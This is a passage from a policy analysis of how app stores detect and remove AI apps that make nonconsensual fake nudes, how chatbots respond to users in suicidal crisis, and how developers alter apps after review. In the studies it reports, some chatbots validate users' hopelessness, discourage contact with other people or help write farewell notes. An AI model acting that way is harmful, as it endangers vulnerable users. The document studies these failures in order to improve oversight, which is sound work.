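The Tech Transparency Project used a looser method for the count it published in January 2026, which found 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Because 38 of the apps were in both stores, the total was 64 different products. The figure of more than 100 apps in the group's April report counts those 38 twice.

The group tested dozens of apps from its top search results and dozens more from a list that the broadcaster CNBC supplied. It uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress them or, with face-swap apps, to put their faces onto naked bodies. The group used only free features, but it sometimes counted an app that had none because the app's home screen offered templates that would show a woman in various states of undress.

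This method misses any app that keeps the prohibited feature behind a paywall and advertises nothing suspicious. Judging by the face-swap audit, there may be many such apps. The method also counts some apps that nobody tested and others that would only put a woman in a bikini. The group did not report how many apps it tested and found harmless, so nobody can work out a failure rate from its figures.

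The survey is more useful as evidence about particular safeguards. One app correctly detected adult content and blurred the picture, but then invited the user to tap to see it. The developer had a working detector and chose not to use it to block anything. After the group contacted him, he said he had strengthened the Android version's filter that same day and needed more time for the iPhone version. Another developer called the result a "potential edge case or enforcement gap", although the group had made an ordinary request without trying to trick the app.

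When the group retested two of the January apps in April, neither produced nudity any longer, but both still showed a woman in a bikini.

### Companion apps that accept photos of real people

Apps can also allow misuse through features incidental to their main purpose. Many AI companion apps let users design their companion's appearance, and some let them base it on a photo. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) looked at how common this is.

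Researchers collected search results from both stores in October 2025 and identified 489 companion apps. They chose 30 of these to examine closely: the ten with the most reviews, ten picked at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten picked at random from the remaining apps. One researcher then went through each app from sign-up to account deletion, recording the screen and sending every companion the same nine messages.

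Of the 30 apps, 14 could create a companion that resembled the person in an uploaded photo. Five of these also let users control the companion's body, for example through poses, revealing clothes or explicit images. Another six generated pictures from written prompts, and the remaining three offered little control.

None of the five riskiest apps was among the ten most reviewed, so a study limited to the most popular apps would have missed them all. Rauh and colleagues examined five of the most popular companion apps, and could therefore describe what most users see but not what the less popular apps allow.

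The 14 apps were counted for having a capability, without a test of whether they would produce sexual images of a real person. For ethical reasons, Brigham and colleagues uploaded screenshots instead of photos of people and did not try to make sexual images of anyone. They also bought no subscriptions. Some of the 14 might reject a real person's photo, or accept it but block requests to undress the companion. Indicator reported that nine of the 30 apps "enable explicit image generation", which overstates the finding because the paper's category also covers apps that only let users choose a pose or revealing clothes.

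One app warned the researcher that an AI-generated picture looked like a photo of a real person, and offered to restyle it. A filter like this can detect that an image is realistic, but not whether the person in it exists or has consented.

The researchers deliberately oversampled popular apps, so the 47% that accepted photos is not an estimate for all companion apps. Of the ten apps drawn from the 90% with the fewest reviews, four accepted photos. That sample is so small that the true share in that group could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

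### What a keyword sample measures

All of these image studies began with searches, so their percentages describe only the apps those searches found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store has a million apps, 200 of which can make fake nudes. A researcher searches the store and finds 100 of those and 50 harmless apps. The researcher would correctly report that 67% of the tested apps were unsafe, although only 0.02% of all apps in the store would be.

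The share of apps found unsafe depends on which apps are counted, even within one study. The 109 unsafe face-swap apps were 70% of those the researchers could test but 26% of those they collected. The 26% figure understates the risk because it includes every untested app as if it were harmless. For instance, the researchers saw sexually suggestive templates, though no nude ones, in 22 of the 50 apps that offered only the developer's own pictures.

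For nudification apps, a keyword sample may still be more useful than the rate across the store, because someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate will also search by keyword, and the audits show that they would find an app quickly. Keyword samples are much less useful for measuring harm that people encounter by accident, such as a homework app whose chatbot turns sexual. Measuring that would require a random sample of all apps with an embedded AI system, and neither Apple nor Google publishes a list of them.

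### Chatbots and users in crisis

A store that does badly with fake nudes may do better or worse with other harms. Nudity is comparatively easy to test for because a tester can see at once whether the app made a prohibited picture. A chatbot's replies to someone who may be suicidal are harder to judge, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on everything the person has said before.

The closest equivalent to the image audits is a 2025 study by Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, summarised in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. The researchers searched app stores for chatbots that claimed to help people in distress and tested 29. According to Scienceline, 24 were mental health chatbots and five were general ones. Each chatbot received the same series of messages, based on a clinical scale for suicide risk, in which the danger became steadily more obvious. No chatbot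 met the original criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other 14 did not.

The most common error involved emergency numbers. Science in Poland reports that many apps gave American numbers when the user had not mentioned a location, and that only slightly more than half gave the right local number even after the user named a country. A reviewer could have found this with one short conversation. But the researchers used their own criteria rather than the stores' rules, so the study shows that the apps were unsafe, but not that Apple or Google failed to enforce a policy.

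*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, concludes that almost all commercial mental health apps without clinical validation respond inadequately to a crisis. The review relies partly on the same 29 chatbots, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

Those chatbots may also have improved, since the models behind such apps have. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright, but most still too readily helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note. Whether users of third-party apps benefit depends on which model each developer uses and how soon the developer switches to a newer one.

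The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most studies in this area use single messages written by researchers. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI to play six different people in crisis in 20-turn conversations. It ran 960 of these conversations with two companion services, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots. A second AI model counted harmful behaviours, such as validating a user's hopelessness or discouraging contact with other people. The companions averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots.

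The two kinds of product differ less clearly than those averages suggest. Grok 4.3, a general chatbot, averaged 12.0, which put it among the companions, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Three of the four companion set-ups were characters on the same service, and the researchers had chosen one of them for its hostile personality. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their approval doesn't show whether the AI applied them correctly. The researchers picked well-known products rather than sampling a store, so the study can't establish how common such failures are among approved apps. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) has an even narrower selection, with 1,674 simulated dialogues on Replika alone.

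A store also can't rely on tests of the model company's own chatbot. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide. They asked each question 100 times on the company's public website and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which outside developers use to build a model into their own products. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the API.

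The likely reason is that companies add instructions and filters to their own chatbots that developers don't automatically get. Cantor and colleagues used the API without such instructions and did not test finished apps, so an app whose developer added some safeguards would probably fall between the two figures.

The Tech Transparency Project found a similar case with images in April. One app produced a picture of a topless woman by sending a photo to another company's model, although that company's own app had refused such requests in the group's tests. The developer said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings.

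## Changes after approval, and the removal of apps

Apple's reviewers approve one numbered version of an app's package. For a calculator app, that approval covers nearly everything the app will do, because the developer has to submit a new version to change its behavior. But when an app uses an AI system on a remote server, that system's behavior can change while the approved package stays the same.

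### What can change without an update

In a made-up example, a language-tutoring app's chatbot breaks the rules once in 10,000 replies when Apple approves it. The developer then moves to a cheaper model, and the rate rises to one in 100. At 100,000 replies a day, violations increase from about ten a day to about 1,000. The app's version number, store page and age rating stay the same. Deleting a sentence from the hidden instructions, or turning off a filter that blocked too many harmless replies, could have caused the same increase.

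The model's supplier can also change how an app behaves after approval. Model companies revise their models and the filters around them, and they retire old versions, which forces developers to move to newer ones. Some let developers request a dated version that stays the same until the company retires it. A developer who doesn't do this may first learn of a change from a user's complaint.

Server changes can also make an app safer, often within hours. In April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project retested two of the apps it had tested in January and found that they no longer made nude images. The group could not tell whether the developers had changed a server or released an update, or whether a supplier had tightened the restrictions on its model. Test results for such apps therefore need a date as well as a version number, and they become less reliable over time.

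### Drift or deception

A developer who switches models to save money and doesn't notice the new one's weaknesses has let the app drift. Bait-and-switch is deliberate.

The store's staff may see the same thing in both cases, a photo app that now undresses people, and they have to infer the developer's intent from the circumstances. A developer who advertises the prohibited feature can hardly claim not to know about it. If fifty apps from one operator all change in the same way, the change is unlikely to be accidental. A developer's reaction to a complaint is weaker evidence, because a dishonest developer can also apologise and switch the feature off for a while.

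Warning a deceptive developer before a ban gives them time to earn more money and prepare a replacement app, but an immediate ban can destroy an honest business over a supplier's error. In a post on Apple's forum, *My app rejected under Guideline 5.6 for “Developer Code of Conduct”*, a developer complains that Apple alleged a hidden feature without identifying the screen or behaviour involved. The developer denies that there is one and had been trying to publish the app since 18 August 2026. The post is one developer's account of one dispute, and Apple may have a good reason to be vague, since explaining what made its reviewers suspicious would help developers who really are hiding something.

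### The network WIRED found

The largest known case became public on 2 November 2026, when the magazine WIRED published *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026). The article links more than 400 apps and web domains to hidden tools for making sexually abusive and violent fake images from users' photos. The apps looked like ordinary AI services, such as language or fitness tools. Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, attributed them to "one operator behind hundreds of disposable apps and domains".

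The figure of 400 includes websites, which have no store listings, although *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (Gangwar, 2026) describes all 400 apps and websites as available across the two stores. The numbers for the stores are much smaller. According to Patel, the researchers identified 27 related apps on Google Play in September, with more than 350,000 downloads between them, and many were rated suitable for all ages. Google had removed most of these before WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19 apps after receiving details of the investigation, a figure that AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) also gives. It is unclear how many had been in Apple's store, and therefore what share Apple removed.

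Apple told WIRED that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the approved web content with pornography. Bouchaud said the apps were disguised to pass review. Both could be right, because a developer can submit an app with harmless content while planning to replace that content after approval.

If Apple's account is complete, even a more careful reviewer would have found nothing before approval, and only a later check could have caught these apps. Apple gave this account to defend its review process, but it is also a strong argument for retesting approved apps.

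At least two other signs were available by then. Someone had posted a review on Google Play warning that one of the apps, with more than 100,000 downloads, contained templates for child sexual abuse material. The operator was also buying large numbers of Facebook and Instagram advertisements for the hidden tools. Meta, which owns both platforms, said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. App store staff can check how developers promote their apps on other platforms.

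### What guideline 2.5.19 adds

Apple had published a rule against this conduct two weeks before WIRED's article. In its 16 October developer news announcement, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple explains that guideline 2.5.19 covers apps that misrepresent what they do during review and then change after approval, for example by adding features that were not in the submitted version. Violations can lead to removal from the store and from Apple's developer programme.

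The rule's text differs somewhat in emphasis from Apple's summary. すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that the rule requires developers to leave out hidden, dormant or undocumented features and to make an app's functions clear to users and reviewers, and that it makes trying to conceal such features in the app's binary a ground for removal. A change made entirely on a server hides nothing in the binary, so it fits Apple's summary better than the removal provision, though the clarity requirement probably covers it.

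Very little of this was new. Apple's April guidelines already banned hidden, dormant and undocumented features. They also required developers to describe every product change specifically in their notes to reviewers, and did not accept generic descriptions. Anyone who tried to trick the review process would lose their apps and "be expelled" from the developer programme. The October wording is if anything weaker, since it makes such apps "subject to" removal. Apple says the new guideline clarifies a long-standing policy previously in guideline 2.3.1. The headline in すまほん!! calls it a hard-line measure, which fairly describes the penalty but overstates the change.

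Apple says in the announcement that it continues to evolve its "tools and resources" to catch such behaviour faster, but it describes no new detection methods. It must already have some way to detect it, because it removed nearly 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch fraud in 2025, although it doesn't say how it found them or how many involved AI.

Apple has restated the loss a developer faces if caught making a false declaration (*L* in the earlier formula), and may or may not have raised the chance of being caught (*p*). Restating the penalty should have almost no effect on an operator with hundreds of disposable apps, who loses little when one is removed. The rule does give Apple a specific provision to cite when it expels a developer, which should help Apple if the developer appeals.

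### When the store leads users to the apps

A store may also promote a prohibited app while it stays listed. For its April 2026 report, the Tech Transparency Project ran its seven searches in both stores from new accounts with no history. As the researchers typed, both stores suggested searches that the researchers had not thought of, and several of these led to more apps that could digitally undress women.

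In three of the seven searches on Apple's store, the first result was a paid advertisement for an app that made nude or topless images, or put a clothed woman's face on a naked body, when the group tested it. Apple sells and places these advertisements itself, and its rules prohibit advertising that promotes adult themes. On Google Play, two searches produced a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. One showed users a gallery of naked AI-generated women and offered a template for undressing a real person.

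A reviewer could have caught that last app just by opening it, and each of the other advertised apps with one plain request. These tests would have taken a few minutes, but the two companies evidently didn't run them before accepting the advertisements.

Store staff could start by running the same searches. These returned 95 apps, which one person could have tested in about two working days at ten minutes each.

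Apple declined to comment, and neither company answered the group's questions about why its search led to these apps. Google said it was still taking action and that "when violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate". That is a reasonable way to handle complaints, but it relies on other people to find the apps.

### From complaint to removal

Removals in 2026 typically began with a list of apps. In January, according to the Tech Transparency Project, both companies asked the group for the names of the apps it had found. A complaint that includes the app's name, the date, the request and the resulting image lets the store's staff try to reproduce the result. They may fail even if the complaint is accurate, because the developer has since added a filter or, in a bait-and-switch, hidden the feature again.

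The lawyer for one app in the January report told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant. The group had judged the app by the templates on its home page, without testing it. Google may well have been right, or it may have applied a narrower definition than the group did.

If the staff confirm a violation, Apple asks the developer to remove the material and submit a plan for complying better, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), which covers the rule on user-generated content as of June. Depending on the developer's answer, Apple may take the app out of the store until the developer can demonstrate improvements. For egregious or repeated violations, it can remove the app immediately and expel the developer.

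This sequence suits drift because it gives a developer who didn't know about a problem a chance to fix it, but it works only if Apple can reach the developer. When the Tech Transparency Project wrote to the developers of the apps it had tested in April, its emails to two developers with apps in Apple's store bounced, even though Apple requires accurate contact details. Apple presumably has other ways to reach a developer, but a user who wants an image deleted has only the published address.

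A developer whose app is removed can correct and resubmit it, and a banned developer may return under a new account and name. Outsiders have trouble tracking these returns because apps are also renamed for legitimate reasons. One app from the April report changed its name and raised its age rating from 16+ to 18+ after the group contacted its developer. The developer kept using the same supplier's model.

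One store's decision does not bind the other. Android Authority reported that an image and video generator from the January survey was still on Google Play after Apple removed it.

### The removal record for 2026

The January count was the first of the year's reports. *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps, but the Tech Transparency Project found only 24 missing. Apple might have restored some apps after a fix or withdrawn them in only some countries.

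Less is known about the summer. Pal (2026) says in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* that Apple removed several apps in July after facing legal action for allegedly allowing them to stay in its store. OECD's *Meta and Apple Fail to Block AI Deepfake App* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes an app in Apple's store that made fake nudes of real women, including prominent American politicians. Meta had approved ads for the app, and both companies acted only after journalists asked about it.

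| 2026 | Who found the apps | Reported | Removed | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 55 on Google Play, 47 at Apple | Apple: 28 (its count) or 24 (the group's); Google: more than two dozen | Three of the apps still appeared in Google Play searches in April |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 20 on Google Play, 18 at Apple | Apple: 15; Google: 7 | An audit of face-swap apps in May |
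| May | Daffalla and colleagues | 41 on Google Play, 68 at Apple | Not given | Legal action over apps in Apple's store |
| July | Parties to the legal action | Not given | Apple: several | An approved app advertised on Meta's platforms |
| August | Journalists | 1 at Apple | Apple: 1 | A test with a 13-year-old's accounts |
| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 across both stores | Apple: 25; Google: 6 (by 28 September) | WIRED's investigation |
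| November | WIRED | Over 400 apps and domains, including 27 apps on Google Play | Apple: 19; Google: most of the 27 | Similar apps still appearing as WIRED finished |

The rows can't be added up, because some apps probably appear in more than one of them and the investigators used different definitions. The rows also don't show whether the number of such apps in the stores rose or fell during the year.

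They do allow a rough comparison of how the companies respond to a list. In January, Apple removed between 51% and 60% of the apps reported in its store, and Google at least 45%. In April, Apple removed 83% and Google 35%, assuming every removed app was among those in the group's search results. The October shares are uncertain because the group didn't publish a total for each store, but its counts for the four accounts give a range. The group found between 61 and 85 different apps with the two Apple accounts, so Apple removed between 29% and 41%. The same method gives a range of 6% to 12% for Google.

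Google therefore looks slower to act on the watchdog's lists, especially in the two later reports. But it had removed most of the WIRED network's 27 apps before the magazine contacted it, while Apple had not removed most of its 19. Google's own monitoring may have found them, or other people may have complained first. A low removal rate can also reflect disagreement about what counts as a violation. Apple and Google may have decided, for example, that some apps showing a woman in a bikini could stay.

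App stores can remove apps quickly once someone gives them a list. Sellers reports that Apple gave its January figure within about a week of hearing from the group and the broadcaster CNBC. By then the apps had hundreds of millions of downloads, so many must have been available for a long time, and the main delay was in noticing them.

### What removal leaves in place

Removed apps can still work on phones that already have them, as the October test showed. If one in ten of the people who downloaded the network's 27 Android apps kept a working copy, about 35,000 copies would have remained in use after Google's removals. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but the true number is unlikely to be zero. Removing an app also doesn't delete the images people have already made with it.

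The same operators often run websites too. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online harms, found that a small number of connected groups run many of these sites on shared hosting. Some of the sites, and most of the chat-app bots that do the same job, accept a virtual currency that people can buy through Apple's or Google's store. A developer whose app is removed from a store may therefore still receive money that customers spent there.

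This concentration could help enforcement. If outsiders can connect hundreds of apps and domains to one operator, Apple and Google should be able to do at least as well, because they also hold developers' account records, payout details and submitted code. Removing all of an operator's apps at once would hurt the operator far more than removing them one by one. Gangwar reports that the company to which WIRED traced the apps erased its public connection to them after being contacted, so a store would do better to investigate before sending a warning.

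An app that Apple has removed may still be able to use rival marketplaces in the European Union and Japan. Apple clarified in its October changes that it will also block apps from those marketplaces if the apps facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children.

### Checking apps again

Stores can catch harmful changes made after approval by repeating the test at regular intervals. If a change happens at a random moment and a single test is enough to reveal it, the change goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, which is six months with yearly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones. A single test is usually enough when an app will digitally undress anyone.

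Repeating the face-swap audit every month for a year would cost a modest sum, about $12,700 in subscriptions plus the testers' time. The testers would have to use the apps as ordinary customers do, because developers who misled the first reviewer may mislead anyone they can identify as a reviewer.

Drift in a chatbot takes more effort to find. A store could send a fixed set of 300 prompts on the day of approval, keep the results and send the same set again later. If the violation rate had risen from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the expected number of violations would have gone from 0.3 to six, which is hard to miss. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed. The store would also have to keep the prompts secret, or developers could block only those 300.

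It is unclear how much of this Apple and Google already do. Google says that it keeps checking apps after publication, and its early removals from the WIRED network fit that claim. Apple's phrase about evolving tools could refer to repeat testing or to something else. A store that runs such tests could say so and publish the share of apps that fail, without revealing the prompts.

A store could also require developers to report when they change the model or weaken a filter. Requiring a report for every edited instruction would be unreasonable, since some developers may edit theirs daily, but a change of model is a clear event that happens less often. Honest developers would mostly comply, and the store's staff could use their reports to decide which apps to retest. If a developer hid a change, the store could prove that a report was missing more easily than it could prove an intention to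 deceive.

Apple can already demand new answers from developers whose apps it has approved. Apple says that from 16 November 2026 its age-rating questionnaire includes a question about whether an app has a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps that do get a minimum rating of 18+. Developers must answer for every app by 12 January 2027, including apps they had no plans to update. Apple could use the same procedure to ask which model an app relies on and when the developer last changed it.

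A developer can't report a model change that the supplier made without telling anyone. The store could therefore require apps with a high potential for harm to use a fixed, dated version of a model, where the supplier offers one. The developer would then have to choose each new version, and could test it before users received it.

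## User reports

A *user report* is a complaint that a user sends to the developer or the platform about something the AI produced. Because people use an app every day, their reports can reveal problems that a store might miss if it retests the app only once a month. Google and Apple require developers to provide a way to send reports, while Valve has built its own into Steam.

### Where a report goes

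Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. According to Li, in *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive*, Google announced the rule in October 2023 as its first separate policy on generative AI, and compared it to the reporting it already required for content that users post. Reports go to the developer, and Google says developers "should utilize" them to improve their filters and moderation, but it sets no deadline for reading them and doesn't ask for copies.

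Google's policy covers chatbots if chatting is a central feature, and apps that generate images or recordings of real people. It exempts apps that only summarise documents and productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as email apps that suggest drafts. A game in which one shopkeeper runs on a language model may not need a report button either, because conversation is hardly central to the game. Google lists non-consensual sexual deepfakes among its examples of prohibited output, but reports made through the app go to the company whose product generated the deepfake.

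Apple's guideline 1.2 also requires a reporting mechanism, along with the filter, blocking feature and published contact details that reviewers look for. Developers must give "timely responses to concerns", but Apple doesn't specify a time limit. The rule was originally written for social networks, and parts of it fit AI poorly. The filter should stop objectionable material "from being posted to the app", but someone who makes a fake nude may save it to their phone without posting it. The blocking feature protects users from each other, so it doesn't help someone who is talking to a chatbot.

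This rule mentioned neither AI nor intimate images in Apple's April 2026 guidelines, but it has mentioned both since 16 October. Rijo found that the new text doesn't quite match Apple's announcement. According to the announcement, apps must "proactively prevent and remove" nonconsensual intimate imagery. The guideline lists such imagery among the challenges these apps present, repeats the four safeguards and makes developers responsible for removing content that breaks the rule. Developers who fail to fix "identified violations after notice" may breach Apple's code of conduct, but the wording doesn't make clear whether a user's report counts as notice or whether notice must come from Apple.

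Apple doesn't normally see reports that users make inside an app. The company says in *App Store* (2025), its risk assessment for the European Union, that it "cannot monitor" defamatory or offensive content inside apps and relies on developers to give users a way to report it. Apple does use software to scan public app reviews for signs of trouble. Such a scan might pick up a warning like the one someone posted on Google Play about an app in the network that WIRED exposed.

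Valve takes reports itself, through a system it introduced in January 2024. Players can report illegal live-generated content through the Steam overlay, a panel that opens on top of a game, according to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*. In its announcement, quoted in Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content*, Valve invites players to report content they "believe should have been caught by appropriate guardrails". Valve says its team assesses customers' reports about games "on a regular basis". Two years after the launch, PC Gamer told readers they "might not have noticed" the report button.

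| | Google Play | Apple's App Store | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Developer | Developer | Valve |
| Who should act | Developer | Developer | Valve's team |
| Deadline | None stated | "Timely" | None stated |
| Does the platform see it? | Only if someone also complains to Google | Only if someone also complains to Apple | Yes |
| What it covers | Offensive AI output | Offensive content | Illegal live-generated content |

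### From violation to handled report

For a report to do any good, someone has to see the output and object to it, take the trouble to report it, and reach a person who will act. The number of reports acted on is therefore

violations × chance that someone present objects × chance that they report × chance that the report is handled.

Two examples with invented numbers show how much the second term matters. In one, characters in an online game make 1,000 offensive remarks a day, and in the other, users of a photo app make 1,000 fake nudes a day.

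| | Offensive game character | Fake nude on request |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone present objects | 60% | 0.1% |
| Chance that they report | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the report is handled | 50% | 50% |
| Reports acted on | 3 per day | 1 every 200 days |

Even three reports a day out of 1,000 violations can be useful, because a single report may be enough if the developer fixes the cause. If violations are independent, the chance that the developer handles at least one report on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the game's characters make a million replies a day, 1,000 violations amount to only one offensive reply in 1,000, so a short test before release would probably miss the problem.

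This works because the game is popular. A small game with the same violation rate but only 1,000 replies a day would have one violation a day, and its developer would handle a report about once every 333 days. Users therefore hardly test obscure apps, though they test popular ones thoroughly.

In the photo app, the only person present is the user, who wanted the picture. The woman in it may never know that it exists. The 0.1% allows for accidents, such as a user who asked for a holiday photo to be retouched and got a nude. A more prominent report button would not help much. Even if five times as many objectors reported and the developer handled every report, that would be only one report every 20 days, during which users would make 20,000 images. A developer that sells the app for this purpose will also handle almost none of the reports.

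Many other harms fall between these two cases. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be comforted by a chatbot that agrees things are hopeless. A user given an emergency number for the wrong country may not realise until they call. Teenagers who get a companion app to talk about sex may have wanted it to. Other users do object, such as those who complained on Reddit that their companions had drifted into romance, but they may post there instead of telling the developer.

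The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe an app is. A game with six reports a day may be much safer than a photo editor with none. In its risk assessment, Apple still treats "the absence or low number" of official orders and takedown notices as a relevant metric of risk in its store. That is reasonable for copied games, because the owners of the originals look for copies. But the number would probably be low for apps that make fake nudes, however many of them were in the store.

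### What the stores report

It is hard to find figures on how many generative apps have the required report button, how often people use it, and how quickly developers respond. Neither Google's policy nor Apple's guideline requires developers to publish them. Outsiders could collect some of this data with little effort. The audit of face-swap apps already involved opening each app, so checking for a report button would have added about a minute. Researchers could measure response times by reporting a real violation and recording how long the developer takes to respond.

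Valve holds the reports from its overlay button, but no public figures seem to exist for those either. Valve's *2025 Transparency Report* (2026) covers only terrorist content, under a separate EU regulation. It describes several other ways to complain, including a flag icon and support tickets, which people can submit anonymously.

The best figures on complaints to the phone app stores come from reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to accept notices of illegal content and publish data on their moderation. The table combines Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) with Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

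| EU, January to June 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Notices received | 2,120 | 2,263 |
| About intellectual property | 1,517 (72%) | 1,825 (81%) |
| About child sexual abuse | 39 | 19 |
| Outcome | Action on 496 notices | 857 actions |
| Median time to act | 4 days | 2 days |

Apple acted on 23% of the notices it received. Apple says rights holders usually settle intellectual property claims without its help, so the share may be higher for other subjects. Google can take several actions on one notice, so an equivalent share can't be calculated.

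Neither company has a category for AI output or fake intimate images. A victim might have filed under privacy, where Google received nine notices, or under "other". Apple received only 603 notices in six months that didn't concern intellectual property. Even if all of them had been about AI, that would be about one for every 230,000 of the store's roughly 140 million monthly users in the EU. Apple's total was also flat. An earlier edition of its *DSA Transparency Report* gives 2,140 notices for the previous six months.

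YouTube received 741,820 notices in the same half-year, over 300 times as many as Google Play. This is partly because anyone can watch a YouTube video and object to it, whereas typically only one person sees an AI's output.

The notice counts leave out some complaints. When a user flags an app for breaking Google's own policies, Google counts any resulting action as moderation on its own initiative. Apple automatically rejects notices that don't include a valid link to something in its store. Apple reports 44 measures under guideline 1.2, but doesn't say how many concerned AI or began with a complaint.

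Later reports should be easier to compare. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced the first round of reports in a common format. Apple's report for the first half of that year also counts downloads. The apps Apple removed in those six months had 259.8 million, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Scams and fraud made up nearly all of Apple's enforcement measures, so this figure provides little information about AI, but it suggests how many people an app can reach before Apple removes it.

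A platform that receives reports may not handle them. In June 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator that oversees Steam under the DSA, began investigating whether Steam has a proper notice system and responded appropriately to complaints about *Plantation Simulator*. Players of the game raised a plantation's output by whipping Black workers. The case does not link the game to AI. The regulator says that Steam gave no indication of having checked the game or reached a decision, even after public criticism. The developer changed the game and eventually asked for its removal. Valve had not yet answered these allegations when the regulator announced them, and the regulator has not established a breach.

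### What users find that testers miss

The main argument for user reports is that users test apps more than any store could pay to. They write in every language the app supports, hold conversations that last for months and ask things no reviewer would think of. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies would escape almost any test before release, but a chatbot that sends a million replies a day would produce it ten times daily.

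Users also keep testing an app after the developer changes it. In the earlier language tutor example, a cheaper model raised the number of violations from about ten a day to 1,000. If users objected and reported as often as the game's players, complaints would rise from about one every 17 days to six a day, which an attentive developer would notice quickly.

Reports take little time to handle at this scale, since six reports at five minutes each would take someone half an hour. If the developer builds it to do so, a report button inside the app can also attach the prompt, the output and the system logs, which public store reviews lack.

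Users can report harmful output only after they have seen it. That may be tolerable for an insult from a game character but is much less so for a sexual message to a child, so developers can't use a report button in place of a filter.

### Journalists, researchers and officials

Outside investigators find violations that users don't report, because they don't depend on a dissatisfied user to complain. They make the prohibited request themselves and record a violation if the app fulfills it. They are almost certain to report what they find, since that is why they ran the test. Most of the known removals of nudification apps in 2026 followed lists from journalists or researchers. The face-swap audit cost less than $10 in subscriptions for each unsafe app it found, though including the researchers' time would raise that figure considerably.

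However, these investigators choose what to look for, and a nude image is easier to test for and explain to readers than a chatbot that slowly encourages someone to stop eating. A newspaper may investigate nudification apps once and move on. Its reporters are also no more likely than a store's reviewers to come across a failure that happens once in 100,000 replies.

Apple appears to act faster on orders from officials than on ordinary notices, but officials seldom send them. EU authorities sent Apple 13 orders to act against illegal content in the first half of 2025, all about apps that allegedly provided or facilitated an illegal service. Apple's median time to comply was zero days, compared with four days for ordinary notices. Google Play received no such orders.

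The DSA also has a scheme for *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators recognise as experts in spotting illegal content. Trusted flaggers sent two notices to Apple's store in those six months and one to Google Play. A child-protection group with that status could submit test results for dozens of apps, so the scheme could do far more about nudification apps than it apparently does.

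### Copying reports to the platform

One proposal is to send the platform a copy of each user report a developer receives. The platform's staff could then see which developers ignore complaints, and whether several apps that use the same model started failing in the same week. They could also use the reports to decide which apps to retest.

Receiving copies of user complaints would take Apple much less work than monitoring every conversation in other companies' apps. Apple has argued to the European Commission that it can't reasonably police what users post in those apps because it doesn't control the content, but its power to remove apps gives it strong influence over that content.

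Volume is a more serious objection. If 1,000 popular apps each produced six reports a day, reading them at five minutes each would take 500 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 63 people. According to PPC Land, Apple had 687 content moderators in June 2026, so this would occupy about 9% of them. Many of the reports would be about bad jokes or wrong answers. Copies of the reports would also give the platform users' private conversations, some about sex or suicide.

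Platforms could reduce the work involved by having developers send only totals, such as the number of reports in each category and the median response time, and forward full copies only for the most serious subjects, such as sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Dishonest developers could still hide the report button or falsify the totals. Valve avoids that problem on Steam because users report through the overlay, which is Valve's own software, so reports don't pass through the developer. Apple and Google could offer something similar on phones because they make the operating systems.

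User reports would do little about fake nudes, because the only person who sees the report button is usually the one who wanted the picture.

### Reports from people who don't use the app

A person shown in an AI-generated image has good reason to complain, but a report button inside the app is little use to someone who has never installed it. Apple's *European Digital Services Act (DSA)* page says that the general public can submit notices about illegal content in its store. The form is open to anyone with an EU IP address, so a schoolgirl in Lyon can use it without having an account in the app, but one in Montreal can't.

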